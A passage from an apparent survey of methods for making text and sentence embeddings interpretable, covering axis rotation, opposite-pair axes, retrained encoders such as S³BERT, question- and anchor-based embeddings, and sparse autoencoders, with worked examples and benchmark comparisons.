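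Some coordinates of BERT therefore carry information about a property that people can name, but this doesn't show that dimension 544 is "the negation dimension". If negation moves vectors along a single direction that combines many coordinates, every coordinate with a sizeable share of that direction will shift, which would explain why so many scored highly. The same coordinates may also respond to other properties. Synonym pairs produced no significant shifts, but this is weak evidence about how BERT represents synonyms, because nothing determines whether "calming" or "soothing" should come first in a pair, and without a fixed order there is no consistent shift to find.

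### Rotating the axes

Researchers first tried to rotate axes into readable positions on word embeddings. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, borrowed a technique that psychologists use to find the themes behind questionnaire answers. It starts from a matrix A with one row per word and one column per dimension, and looks for a rotation T such that Λ = AT has only a few large values in each row and column. The quantity to minimise is

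f(Λ) = (1 − κ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₗ≠ⱼ λᵢⱼ² λᵢₗ² + κ Σⱼ Σᵢ Σₗ≠ᵢ λᵢⱼ² λₗⱼ²

The first sum grows when a word has large values on several dimensions, the second grows when a dimension has large values for many words, and κ sets the balance between them. A word at (0.6, 0.8) adds 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 0.46 to the first sum. If the rotation moves it to (1, 0), it adds nothing. The same rotation applies to all 306,491 words in the vocabulary, so the result is a compromise.

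To measure the effect of rotation, Park and colleagues took the top five words of each dimension and added an intruder, a word with a low value there. They divided the average distance from the intruder to the five words by the average distance among the five. The best rotation raised this ratio from 1.26 to 1.60 for skip-gram, a version of word2vec, and from 1.10 to 1.29 for GloVe. Before rotation, one skip-gram dimension had the top words "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic", while a dimension of the rotated vectors had "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet". The ratio covers only the top five words per dimension, so it doesn't show that middling values are also interpretable.

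This method finds whatever axes the data favour. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, instead look for an axis that matches a chosen property. Their method, DensRay, needs words with one of two labels, such as positive and negative. It finds the unit vector q that maximises qᵀAq, where

A = α₁ Σ ddᵀ (pairs with different labels) − α₂ Σ ddᵀ (pairs with the same label)

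Here d is the difference between the vectors of two words, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. The best q is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find without gradual training. For instance, if "good" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "bad" at (−0.6, 0.8), then d = (1.2, 0) and q = (1, 0). A rotation then makes q the first axis.

Dufter and Schütze used such axes to rank unseen words by sentiment or concreteness. The rank correlation with reference scores averaged 0.581 for DensRay and 0.618 for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The direction perpendicular to that boundary can also serve as an axis, and the rest of the set can be filled in at random, so the rotation itself contributes nothing to the ranking.

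The mathematics also applies to sentence encoders. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016), which introduced DensRay's forerunner, states that its method also works on sentence embeddings. But a sentence encoder has no fixed vocabulary, so researchers must choose the texts from which to compute a rotation, and the resulting axes depend on that choice.

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, recently revived the idea for models that handle images and text together. Their method, CEDAR, learns a rotation U that concentrates each image embedding z in a few coordinates. It subtracts the mean embedding b, rotates, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values (the operation Πₖ), and rotates back:

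ẑ = U⁻¹ Πₖ(U(z − b)) + b

Training adjusts U to bring ẑ close to z, while k falls from the full number of dimensions to about ten. CEDAR then names each new axis after the closest word in a list, much as DMA does. It named one axis "lure", and the images with the highest values on that axis show fish, anglers and fishing equipment.

Kubaty and colleagues argue that embeddings look tangled mainly because their axes are badly placed, not because they have too few dimensions. The results only partly support this. In a small study with eight images, 23 participants tended to prefer CEDAR's concepts to those of one type of sparse autoencoder. However, to keep 75% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, CEDAR needed an average of 11.5 of its 768 coordinates, while the best sparse autoencoder needed 4.2 of its 6,144 features. That autoencoder still did better on a measure that adjusts for its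 larger choice of features. CEDAR's rotation is also lossless only if all 768 coordinates are kept, so a person reading the top ten sees an approximation. The experiments used image embeddings, so it is unclear how well the method would work on sentence encoders.

### Opposites as axes

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, gave up the requirement that axes be perpendicular. They drew on the semantic differential, a survey technique in which people place a word on scales between opposites such as cold and hot. For each of 1,468 pairs of opposites, they subtracted one word vector from the other and used the difference as an axis. If these differences are the rows of a matrix D, the new coordinates E of a word vector w satisfy

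DᵀE = w, with the solution E = (Dᵀ)⁺ w

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. This is not the same as measuring the word's similarity to each axis. Suppose cold–hot points along (1, 0), soft–hard along (0.6, 0.8), and a word lies at (1, 0). Its dot products with the axes are 1 and 0.6, but its POLAR coordinates are 1 and 0, because the first axis alone is enough to rebuild the word.

POLAR thus avoids counting overlapping axes twice, but it can become unstable. If soft–hard pointed along (0.995, 0.1), almost parallel to cold–hot, a word at (0.6, 0.8) would get the coordinates −7.36 and 8. Mathew and colleagues warn that this instability makes the results meaningless when the number of pairs is close to the number of latent dimensions (300 for their word vectors). They report that POLAR vectors otherwise performed about as well as the originals on standard language tasks, and that the dimensions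 POLAR ranked as most relevant to a word usually matched people's choices.

*SensePOLAR* (2023) applies the method to BERT's vectors for words in context. Its poles are word senses, so black–white as colours and black–white as ethnicities are separate axes. *TOPol* (2025) searches documents on a topic, rather than words, for axes of opposition and names the axes only after finding them. Opposites suit properties such as sentiment, which the topic list used with CES leaves out, but they are much less useful for subjects like viruses or team sports, which have no natural opposite.

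### Retraining the encoder

One can train an encoder to have readable dimensions instead of looking for them. Opitz and Frank (2022) did this with S³BERT in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*. They started from all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a sentence encoder with 384 dimensions, and reserved a block of 16 dimensions for each of 15 measures of meaning. The remaining 144 dimensions form a residual for everything else.

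The measures come from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that draws a sentence as a graph of who did what to whom and also marks features such as negation. A parser produced graphs for 1.5 million pairs of sentences. For each pair, Opitz and Frank computed how similar the two graphs were on each measure, and trained the model with two losses:

L₁ = (1/15) Σₖ [Mₖ − βₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ)]²

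L₂ = [cos(old(s), old(s′)) − cos(new(s), new(s′))]²

In L₁, Mₖ is the graphs' similarity on measure k, Fₖ and F′ₖ are the corresponding blocks of the two sentences' vectors, and βₖ is a learned scaling factor. Minimizing L₁ makes the negation blocks of two sentences similar, for instance, when their graphs are similar in negation. L₂ keeps the overall similarity of sentences s and s′ close to what it was in the original encoder. Training changed only the last two layers, and the finished encoder runs without the parser.

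The table gives rank correlations, times 100, between cosine similarities and graph similarities on 2,500 test pairs. For the middle column, an optimisation program sorted the old encoder's dimensions into the best possible blocks without retraining it.

| Measure | Old encoder, all dimensions | Old encoder, sorted into blocks | S³BERT block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | −2.0 | 3.4 | 33.0 |
| Quantifiers ("two", "all") | 11.5 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
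| Named entities | −14.4 | −0.3 | 51.1 |
| Semantic roles (who did what) | 48.3 | 44.9 | 60.8 |
| Shared concepts | 76.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |

This structure did not reduce accuracy. The correlation with human similarity ratings on the STS benchmark was 83.7, versus 83.1 for the original encoder. Without L₂, it fell to 51.7. The blocks can also help explain why human ratings differ from the model's scores. S³BERT gives "two cats are looking at a window" and "a white cat looking out of a window" a similarity of about 0.7, while the human rating is only 0.52. The quantifier blocks of the two sentences have a cosine of −0.15, so the gap may come from the difference in the number of cats.

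S³BERT is a new encoder, and its blocks don't explain the old one. L₂ makes the two models agree on overall similarity, but the negation block was trained using AMR graphs, and no sorting of the old coordinates produced anything comparable. The old encoder may still encode negation in a direction that combines many coordinates, which sorting can't find. Even within S³BERT, the named blocks explain less than they seem to. On the STS benchmark, similarity in the unnamed residual had a rank correlation of 99.3 with the model's overall similarity, so the residual alone almost reproduces the model's ranking.

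### Directions instead of axes

Tehenan (2025), in *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings*, drops the search for readable axes and looks for directions in the existing space. The theory starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two texts occur as a pair than chance would predict:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

If two sentences form a training pair eight times as often as chance would predict, their PMI is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Tehenan argues that contrastive training makes the dot product of two sentences' embeddings approximately proportional to the sentences' PMI, plus a constant. An embedding then summarises which texts a sentence tends to be paired with, and sentences that share a feature, such as having a dog as their subject, should have embeddings that are close together.

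All length-1 embeddings lie on a sphere, and the sentences that express a feature F with at least a chosen probability τ occupy a region of it. Relations between regions correspond to relations between features. For instance, the region for "corgi" should fall inside the region for "dog". Features that never occur together have separate regions, and features that sometimes occur together have overlapping ones.

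Mapping a region in hundreds of dimensions is impractical, so Tehenan represents it by its average direction:

μ = Σ f(x) / ‖Σ f(x)‖

where the sum runs over example sentences that have the feature. Two examples at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give μ ≈ (0.71, 0.71). The dot product of μ with a new embedding then measures how strongly the new text expresses the feature. This is the best estimate of the direction if the examples scatter evenly around a centre. If they share something else as well, such as all being questions, μ will include that too.

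The theory also implies that directions can be combined. Adding the directions for "North America" and "South America" should give one for "America", and subtracting the direction for "puppy" from the one for "dog" should give one for the difference in meaning. The experiments don't test this. One step of the theory equates each coordinate with the strength of one feature. This is unjustified because, by the rotation argument, dot products can't single out any particular set of coordinates.

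The experiments covered four encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2 and a multilingual version of E5. In the first experiment, Tehenan replaced a word in a sentence with more general or more specific words from WordNet, a lexical database. A sentence with a specific word, such as "corgi", was closest to one with a more general term in 44% to 81% of cases, depending on the encoder and the subject. Tehenan also tested whether similarity falls as the replacement word becomes more general, from "dog" to "mammal" to "animal". It did in 54% to 74% of cases, compared with 50% for a random ordering of two items. The hierarchy is therefore visible but weak, particularly at the more general levels.

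Another experiment used TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six broad classes, such as people and places, and into finer classes within them. Tehenan computed three average directions per class and assigned each question to the class of the nearest one. This method classified 79.2% of questions correctly on the broad classes and 71.4% on the fine ones, compared with 88.5% and 71.2% for a trained linear classifier. The averages did as well as the classifier on the fine classes but clearly worse on the broad ones, probably because each broad class covers too many kinds of question for three averages to represent.

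### Coordinate, block or direction

The evidence favours directions over single coordinates. A baseline result from Opitz and Frank is hard to reconcile with a separate concept for each coordinate. They compared sentences using only 16 of the old encoder's 384 dimensions, picked at random, and the rank correlation with concept overlap was still 64.5, compared with 76.7 for all 384. Information about subject matter is spread so widely that almost any handful of coordinates contains a good deal of it. If each coordinate stood for one subject, a random 4% of them would miss most subjects.

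Blocks of dimensions can represent aspects of meaning well, but the successful example required retraining. Directions can be used without retraining the encoder. They rotate with the embeddings, and there can be more of them than dimensions. The main weakness of the evidence for directions is that sorting texts correctly shows only that the information is present, not that the encoder organises its space around the concept. The TREC results also suggest that a broad concept may need several directions. A single coordinate can still be informative if it happens to lie close to a meaningful direction, as dimension 544 may for negation in BERT.

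## Can yes/no questions or sample texts serve as the dimensions?

S³BERT has named blocks but also a large unnamed residual. Other researchers start with a complete list of readable dimensions and then compute a text's value on each. A dimension can be a question, such as "Is the text about sport?", where yes is 1 and no is 0. It can also be a sample text, where the value is the new text's similarity to the sample.

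Papers on these embeddings often mix two aims. One is to explain an existing encoder. The readable values must then come from that encoder's latent vectors, and the test is faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the encoder represents. The other is to replace the encoder with a readable one, in which case the values can come from anywhere as long as they are correct and useful for tasks such as search. Even a perfect replacement may explain nothing about the original encoder because its values, like ESA's scores, can be the same whichever encoder one is studying.

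### Asking a language model

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced QA-Emb, a replacement of this kind. A large language model (LLM) supplies the yes/no answers. With the questions "Does the input mention time?" and "Is it about sport?", a text about last night's match would get the embedding (1, 1).

Benara and colleagues used yes/no questions to predict brain activity in three people who listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a brain scanner. GPT-4 generated 674 questions from six prompts. Some prompts asked it to use its knowledge of neuroscience or to brainstorm properties of sentences in stories, and others included examples from the data. Smaller language models answered the questions for each ten-word stretch of a story, and a linear model predicted the brain's response from the answers.

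To prune the list, Benara and colleagues used elastic net, a form of regression that removes uninformative questions by setting their weights to zero. For one listener, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122 between predicted and measured responses, compared with 0.118 for an earlier readable embedding with 985 dimensions. Across all three listeners, QA-Emb did 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best LLaMA language model. The 29 questions suit neuroscience because researchers can check which parts of the brain respond to, say, descriptions of places.

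A language model can also prune the questions. For four collections of texts, GPT-4 kept an average of about 26 relevant questions from a general list of 100. This doubled a score for how well the embeddings separated the classes in each collection, from 0.095 to 0.191.

The main drawback is cost, because a language model has to answer every question for every text. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, calculated the cost of asking 10,000 questions about each passage in MS MARCO, a search collection of about 8.8 million passages. The 88 billion answers would take 4.4 billion calls, even with 20 questions per prompt, and cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model at the time.

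The answers can also be wrong, even when the question is clear. Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 classification tasks, and the worst results came from the question "Is the input about math research?" The models answered yes for most texts from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, so their accuracy was close to chance.

To reduce computation, Benara and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict all 674 answers in one run. Its answers matched the language model's 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation with brain responses fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Like S³BERT, the fine-tuned network is a new encoder, so studying it reveals little about the original.

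### Answering from an encoder's vector

Sun and colleagues used an existing sentence encoder both to find the questions and to answer them. Their method is called CQG-MBQA, for contrastive question generation and multi-task binary question answering. The encoder is UAE-Large-V1, which outputs 1,024 numbers per text. The questions come from four steps:

1. Encode 6.8 million texts and sort their latent vectors into 5,000 clusters.
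2. For each cluster, show GPT-4o-mini six texts from it, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere. Ask for ten questions whose answer is yes for the six and no for the rest.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini answer each question for five texts from the cluster and five from outside it. The question's quality is the share of yes answers inside minus the share outside.
4. Keep up to four of the best questions per cluster, and drop any question that is too similar to one already kept (a cosine above 0.8).

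The texts from neighbouring clusters make the questions more specific. Sun and colleagues use a cluster of whales and dolphins as an example. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes, but a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from both. If a question gets four yes answers out of five inside the cluster and one out of five outside, its quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The procedure left 9,614 questions.

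GPT-4o-mini then answered each question for about 1,000 texts, and these answers served as training data for one small classifier per question. For a text t, the value on question i is

yᵢ = 1 if σ(Cᵢ(f(t))) > 0.5, otherwise 0

Here f is the encoder, Cᵢ is the classifier for question i, and σ converts the classifier's output into a probability. Training changes the classifiers and leaves the encoder frozen. Each classifier takes only the latent vector as input, not the words of the text. The encoder runs once per text and all the questions share its output, which lowers the estimated cost for MS MARCO to $41, of which about $31 is for the training answers and $10 is for renting an old graphics card.

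Sun and colleagues present CQG-MBQA as a readable alternative to ordinary encoders, but it is also a supervised probe of UAE-Large-V1. If a classifier correctly answers a question about texts it was not trained on, UAE-Large-V1's embeddings must contain information related to that question.

The classifiers agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 96% of answers for held-out texts, but always answering no would have given 88% agreement. They matched 97% of GPT-4o-mini's yes answers, but GPT-4o-mini had answered no in 26% of the cases where they answered yes. Half of the texts sampled for each question came from the question's own cluster, where yes is most common, so the share of the classifiers' yes answers that are false could well be higher on arbitrary texts.

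Even a correct answer does not establish what the encoder represents. Sun and colleagues compare the titles of two medical studies, one on cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people and one on dark chocolate and blood pressure. Both get a yes for "Is the research based on data collected from human participants?" The latent vectors may represent the use of human participants, or they may represent only the subject of clinical nutrition. Most studies in that subject have human participants, and the classifier may have learned the connection from its training data. As with Tehenan's directions, a correct answer shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the encoder's similarity scores.

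The questions also give looser evidence of how the encoder groups texts, since each one describes a difference between groups of texts that UAE-Large-V1 places in separate clusters. However, GPT-4o-mini generated the questions from the texts, so a question may describe a difference that did not affect the clustering.

### Too many questions to read

When all values are 0 or 1, the cosine between two texts is easy to explain because its numerator is the number of questions with a yes answer for both texts. If one text has 4 yes answers, another has 9, and they share 3, the cosine is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5, and each shared question accounts for a third of it.

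Sun and colleagues measure cognitive load, the effort a person needs to understand a similarity score, by counting the yes answers that two texts share. The average was 449 per pair for CQG-MBQA and 1,467 for a version that writes questions the way QA-Emb does. Every step in the calculation is readable, but few people would read 449 questions to find out why two sentences are similar. Raising the threshold for a yes answer above 0.5 shortens the list, but the similarity scores then match human ratings less well.

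In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) shorten the list by summarising it. They divide the texts into 40 clusters, then repeatedly split every cluster into five until the fourth level has about 5,000 clusters. At every level they generate questions as Sun and colleagues did. The second level has 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914.

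They then link each question to a more general one from the parent cluster. A language model rewrites both questions as statements, and a model trained to recognise entailment estimates how likely the specific statement is to imply the general one. They choose the parent with the highest probability. To explain a similarity score, they replace each shared question with its parent and remove duplicates.

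In one example, a question about low blood pressure and a passage that answers it share several yes answers at the fourth level. "Is the article concerned with enhancing understanding or skills?" replaces two questions, "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?" and one about use in coursework. "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" replaces two others, one of them about health or medical conditions. The second replacement is doubtful, since a text can be about health without discussing anatomy.

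Oda and colleagues report that for many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the specific questions entail the general ones they link to. Many of the links could still be faulty, and the same entailment model chose the links and produced this figure. The replacement also doesn't check whether the parent's own classifier outputs yes for the two texts.

The links shorten the explanation without changing the embedding, so task scores stay the same. One can also use the third level alone as a smaller embedding. Its correlation with human similarity ratings, times 100, was 78.8, compared with 79.3 for the fourth level, which has four times as many questions. Scores on search tasks fell more, from 31.6 with the fourth level to 27.3 with the third. General questions were most useful when the threshold was high. Specific questions then got a no for almost every text, and a small set of general questions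 did better than an equal number of specific ones.

Oda and colleagues' classifiers also read the latent vectors of UAE-Large-V1, so the same limits apply to what their answers reveal about the encoder.

### Sample texts as dimensions

Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, drop the questions and use similarities to sample texts, which they call anchors. For anchors a₁, …, aₙ, the embedding of a text t is

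LDIR(t) = ⟨cos(f(t), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(t), f(aₙ))⟩

Anchor texts can serve as the dimensions by replacing the concept names in the CES calculation. Each value can be any number between −1 and 1, so it carries more information than a yes or no, and 200 to 500 anchors are enough.

The anchors should differ from one another, because similar anchors give nearly identical values. Wang, Shen and Huang choose them by farthest-point sampling. The procedure starts from one text and repeatedly adds the text whose distance to its nearest anchor is largest:

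next anchor = the x that maximises minⱼ d(x, aⱼ)

Suppose four texts have latent vectors in a plane: a football report at 0 degrees, a rugby report at 20, a film review at 90 and a tax guide at 130. The distance d is the angle between two vectors, and the football report is the first anchor.

| Text | Distance to nearest anchor, round 1 | Distance to nearest anchor, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rugby report | 20° | 20° |
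| Film review | 90° | 40° |
| Tax guide | 130° (chosen) | – |

In round 1 the tax guide is farthest from the football report, so it becomes the second anchor. The film review is 90 degrees from the football report but only 40 from the tax guide, so its distance to the nearest anchor falls to 40. The rugby report is only 20 degrees from its nearest anchor, so the film review becomes the third. The rugby report is left out because it nearly duplicates the football report. Its embedding is (0.94, −0.34, 0.34), which are its cosines with the football report, the tax guide and the film review, in the order they were selected.

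The procedure covers the whole space with few anchors, but it tends to pick outliers early, because a garbled or very unusual text is far from everything else.

LDIR takes its values directly from the encoder's own similarities, without a trained classifier or answers from a language model. In this respect it describes the encoder as closely as CES does, although it is presented as a new embedding. Anchors also avoid a possible weakness of CES, which has to embed category names of only a few words. Wang, Shen and Huang found that anchors of up to 100 tokens worked clearly better than longer ones. With at least 240 anchors, those under 20 tokens did about as well as those between 20 and 100, so short texts can make good anchors.

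However, an anchor is harder to interpret than a named concept. In one example, the title of a paper on recognising names in texts has a similarity of 0.76 to an anchor on the same subject and 0.53 to one about detecting emotions in dialogues with tutoring software. The 0.53 could reflect language technology, computer science or the style of research writing, and a reader can't tell which from the score. If the dimension were the CES concept "Computational linguistics", the reader would at least know which subject the score refers to. Wang, Shen and Huang themselves rate LDIR's interpretability below that of yes/no questions.

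They also tried to make the values more specific by using four encoders fine-tuned for grammar, similarity, sentiment and inference, so that a value could mean "similar to this anchor in sentiment". The average correlation with three sets of similarity ratings was 61.4, compared with 74.4 for CQG-MBQA.

To measure cognitive load, Wang, Shen and Huang set each text's 25 highest values to 1 and the rest to 0. With 500 anchors, two texts shared 14 anchors on average, compared with 449 questions for CQG-MBQA, partly because two texts with 25 ones each cannot share more than 25. These binary embeddings correlated less with human ratings than the full embeddings did (75.9 versus 82.8), so a person who reads only the top anchors misses information that the full embedding uses.

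### Senses built into the encoder

Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, train a readable encoder from scratch. Their network gives each token eight vectors, called senses, which don't depend on context. A transformer then decides how much each sense of each token contributes to the output at position i:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ c(xⱼ)ₗ

Here c(xⱼ)ₗ is sense ℓ of token xⱼ, and α is its weight. Averaging the outputs gives the sentence embedding, which is therefore a sum of eight vectors, one per sense. Because the parts are vectors rather than coordinates, the decomposition still holds if the axes are rotated.

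The design guarantees that the embedding splits into eight parts, but not that each part has a clear meaning. After training the model to recognise writing styles, Anand and colleagues looked for the styles that activated each sense most. One sense covers humour, sarcasm, metaphor and offensive language, and another covers missing capitals and misspellings. On a test of style recognition, iBERT scored 38.3%, compared with 31.6% for a BERT model trained on the same data.

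To test these labels, Anand and colleagues removed one sense at a time and measured how far texts with a style were from texts without it. Removing the sense for capitals and misspellings reduced this distance by 66% for its own styles, while the average change for other styles was close to zero. Removing the sense linked to determiners and certainty reduced the distance by only 7% for its own styles.

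The senses are also less separate than they appear from the average percentage changes. When Anand and colleagues removed a sense, the mean distance for the other styles fell by 22% to 41%, depending on the sense. The average percentage change can still be near zero if some styles with small distances show large percentage increases. iBERT is purely a replacement, since it doesn't reuse anything from an existing encoder.

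### Scores against a dense encoder

The table compares the methods with UAE-Large-V1, the dense encoder most of them are built on. The similarity score is the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over seven datasets. The search score is higher when relevant documents appear high among the first ten results (six datasets), and the clustering score measures how well automatic groups match known categories (seven datasets). All scores are multiplied by 100.

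| Method | Dimensions | Similarity | Search | Clustering | Work per text after the encoder run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-Large-V1 | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 | none |
| QA-Emb, re-created by Sun and colleagues | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 10,654 small classifiers |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 | 9,614 small classifiers |
| Hierarchical questions, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 13,914 small classifiers |
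| Hierarchical questions, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 | 36.9 | 3,462 small classifiers |
| LDIR on UAE-Large-V1 | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 500 cosines |
| LDIR on UAE-Large-V1 | 200 | 82.0 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 200 cosines |

The QA-Emb row measures a modified version of the method, for which Sun and colleagues adapted one of the original prompts to general texts and used their own classifiers to answer the questions. In the original, Benara and colleagues chose questions for a particular task and had a language model answer them. The small gain of the hierarchical questions over CQG-MBQA doesn't come from the hierarchy. When Oda and colleagues rebuilt CQG-MBQA in their own set-up, with 16,419 questions, it scored 79.3 on similarity, the same as their fourth level.

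As replacements, the question methods are weakest at search, probably because search often requires choosing between passages on the same subject, which get the same answers to most questions. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, scores 43.2 on the same datasets and is also easy to interpret. LDIR does better than the question methods but still scores almost ten points below its encoder.

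These scores measure agreement with human judgments, not with the encoder, so they are a poor guide to how well a method explains the encoder. With enough dimensions, readable labels may not matter. At 800 anchors, randomly chosen texts did about as well as those from farthest-point sampling, so such methods need random texts as a control. On a newer encoder from the SBERT family, LDIR with 500 anchors scored 39.4 on clustering, slightly above the encoder's own 38.9. This would be a small gain if LDIR were replacing the encoder, but it is a problem for an explanation because it suggests that the new space groups texts differently from the encoder.

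## Which concepts appear when nobody lists them in advance?

Each score in a CES vector corresponds to a concept that someone listed in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of features from a large collection of latent vectors. Each feature is a direction in the latent space, and the SAE approximates a vector by adding up a few features.

Researchers have mostly applied SAEs to language models. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, describes SAEs that split the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into features, one token at a time. With a sentence encoder, the SAE can process the single vector for the whole text. It needs only this vector, so it also works on proprietary models. In an early study of this kind, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's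 text-embedding-3-small.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the output of e5-large-v2. Their SAE processes a latent vector x in three steps:

1. The SAE's own encoder subtracts a learned offset b and computes one number per feature: z_pre = W_enc(x − b).
2. The top-k step sets negative numbers to 0, keeps the k largest of the rest and sets all others to 0. The result is z.
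3. The decoder rebuilds the vector: x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is the feature's activation, meaning how strongly it is present in the text. The first step resembles the CES calculation M · l, except that training sets the rows of the matrix. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose the sentence encoder outputs two numbers per text, b is 0, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). People later name these features "Spain", "sport" and "medicine". The rows of W_enc are the same three directions. The text about a Spanish football club has the latent vector (0.6, 0.8), as before.

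- The encoder computes 0.6 for Spain, 0.8 for sport and −0.96 for medicine.
- With k = 2, the top-k step leaves (0.6, 0.8, 0).
- The decoder computes 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.8), so the loss is 0.

With k = 1, only sport stays active. The decoder outputs (0, 0.8) and the loss is 0.6² = 0.36. A fourth feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) would have an activation of 1 and reconstruct the text's embedding perfectly on its own. Therefore, when few features can be active at once, training favours separate features for common combinations, such as Spanish football, even if the SAE already has features for both parts.

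*Latent Terms* (2026) describes another kind of SAE, which replaces the top-k step with a penalty λ Σ|zᵢ| added to the loss. The penalty pushes most activations to 0, but it also makes the remaining ones too small. For example, if an activation of 1 would rebuild a vector perfectly and λ is 0.2, the combined loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 0.9. The top-k step avoids this shrinkage.

Some features may never reach the top k on any text. Training then has no reason to change them, and they stay useless. Both studies add an auxiliary loss to prevent this. It takes the error that the active features leave, e = x − x̂, and asks the unused features to rebuild it:

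L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

ê is the sum of the strongest unused features, each multiplied by its activation. The total loss is L + αL_aux, where α is 0.1 for Shin and Kim and usually 1/32 for O'Neill and colleagues. In the example with k = 1, the error is (0.6, 0), so the auxiliary loss would turn an unused feature towards Spain. After training, 0.74% of the features in Shin and Kim's largest SAE were unused. O'Neill and colleagues had no unused features.

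The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over all texts, and x̄ is the average latent vector. The share is 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Shin and Kim's SAE has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active per text. It explained 92.6% of the variance on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, and an SAE a third the size explained 91.4%.

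O'Neill and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. The SAEs explained about 77% of the variance in both collections with 16 of 3,072 features active, and about 88% with 64 of 9,216 active. Most of the gain came from having more features active at once. According to their fitted curves, doubling the total number of features removes only 8% to 12% of the remaining error, while doubling the active features from 16 to 32, in SAEs with 6,144 features, removed 21% to 25%.

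### Naming a feature and testing the name

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have a meaning people can name. O'Neill and colleagues therefore used one language model to name each feature and another to test the name. GPT-4o, as the "Interpreter", read the five abstracts with the highest activations and some random abstracts on which the feature was inactive, then described the difference in at most eight words.

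GPT-4o-mini, as the "Predictor", received this name and six other abstracts, one at a time. The feature was active on three of them. For each abstract, the Predictor gave its confidence that the feature would be active, from −1 to 1. The name's score is the correlation between these confidences and the truth, coded as 1 for active and −1 for inactive. For instance, confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 for the active abstracts and −0.9, −1 and −0.8 for the inactive ones give a correlation of 0.89, even though the Predictor got one active abstract wrong.

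The median correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astrophysics SAEs and between 0.65 and 0.71 for the machine-learning ones. It was higher for SAEs with fewer features, which O'Neill and colleagues suggest are broader and therefore easier to identify.

These medians show that most of the names are informative, but the test is lenient. The inactive abstracts are random, so they are usually about another subject. A feature that responds only to dwarf galaxies could be named "galaxies" and still score well. The scores of individual features are also unreliable, because with only six abstracts, correlations for an uninformative name would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The scores also depend on the Predictor's ability. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo made the predictions, names written by GPT-4o scored about the same as those written by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

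Shin and Kim used GPT-4o-mini to name their features from the sentences that activated them most strongly. They instructed it to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences had no clear common theme. They report that it gave coherent names to most of the features they submitted, but they didn't test the names on new sentences. A name may therefore fit the strongest examples but miss what the feature does on the many sentences that activate it weakly.

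Another test measures whether features are coherent without naming them. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs with 24,576 features on SimLM, a search encoder, using the MS MARCO passages and half a million of its queries. For each feature, they mixed the nine passages with the highest activations with one random passage on which the feature was inactive, and asked GPT-4.1 mini to find the intruder. It succeeded 86% of the time with 32 active features, compared with 46% for SimLM's 768 original dimensions. Guessing would give 10%, so the original dimensions are somewhat coherent, but the SAE features are much more so.

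Choosing the number of active features involves a trade-off. The table's search score measures how high the right passage ranks when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals. It is the average of 1 divided by the passage's rank, with 0 counted when the passage is not in the first ten. SimLM's original vectors score 0.411.

| Active features per text (average) | Variance explained | Search score | Intruder found |
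|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 81% | 0.328 | 86% |
| 48 | 84% | 0.338 | 83% |
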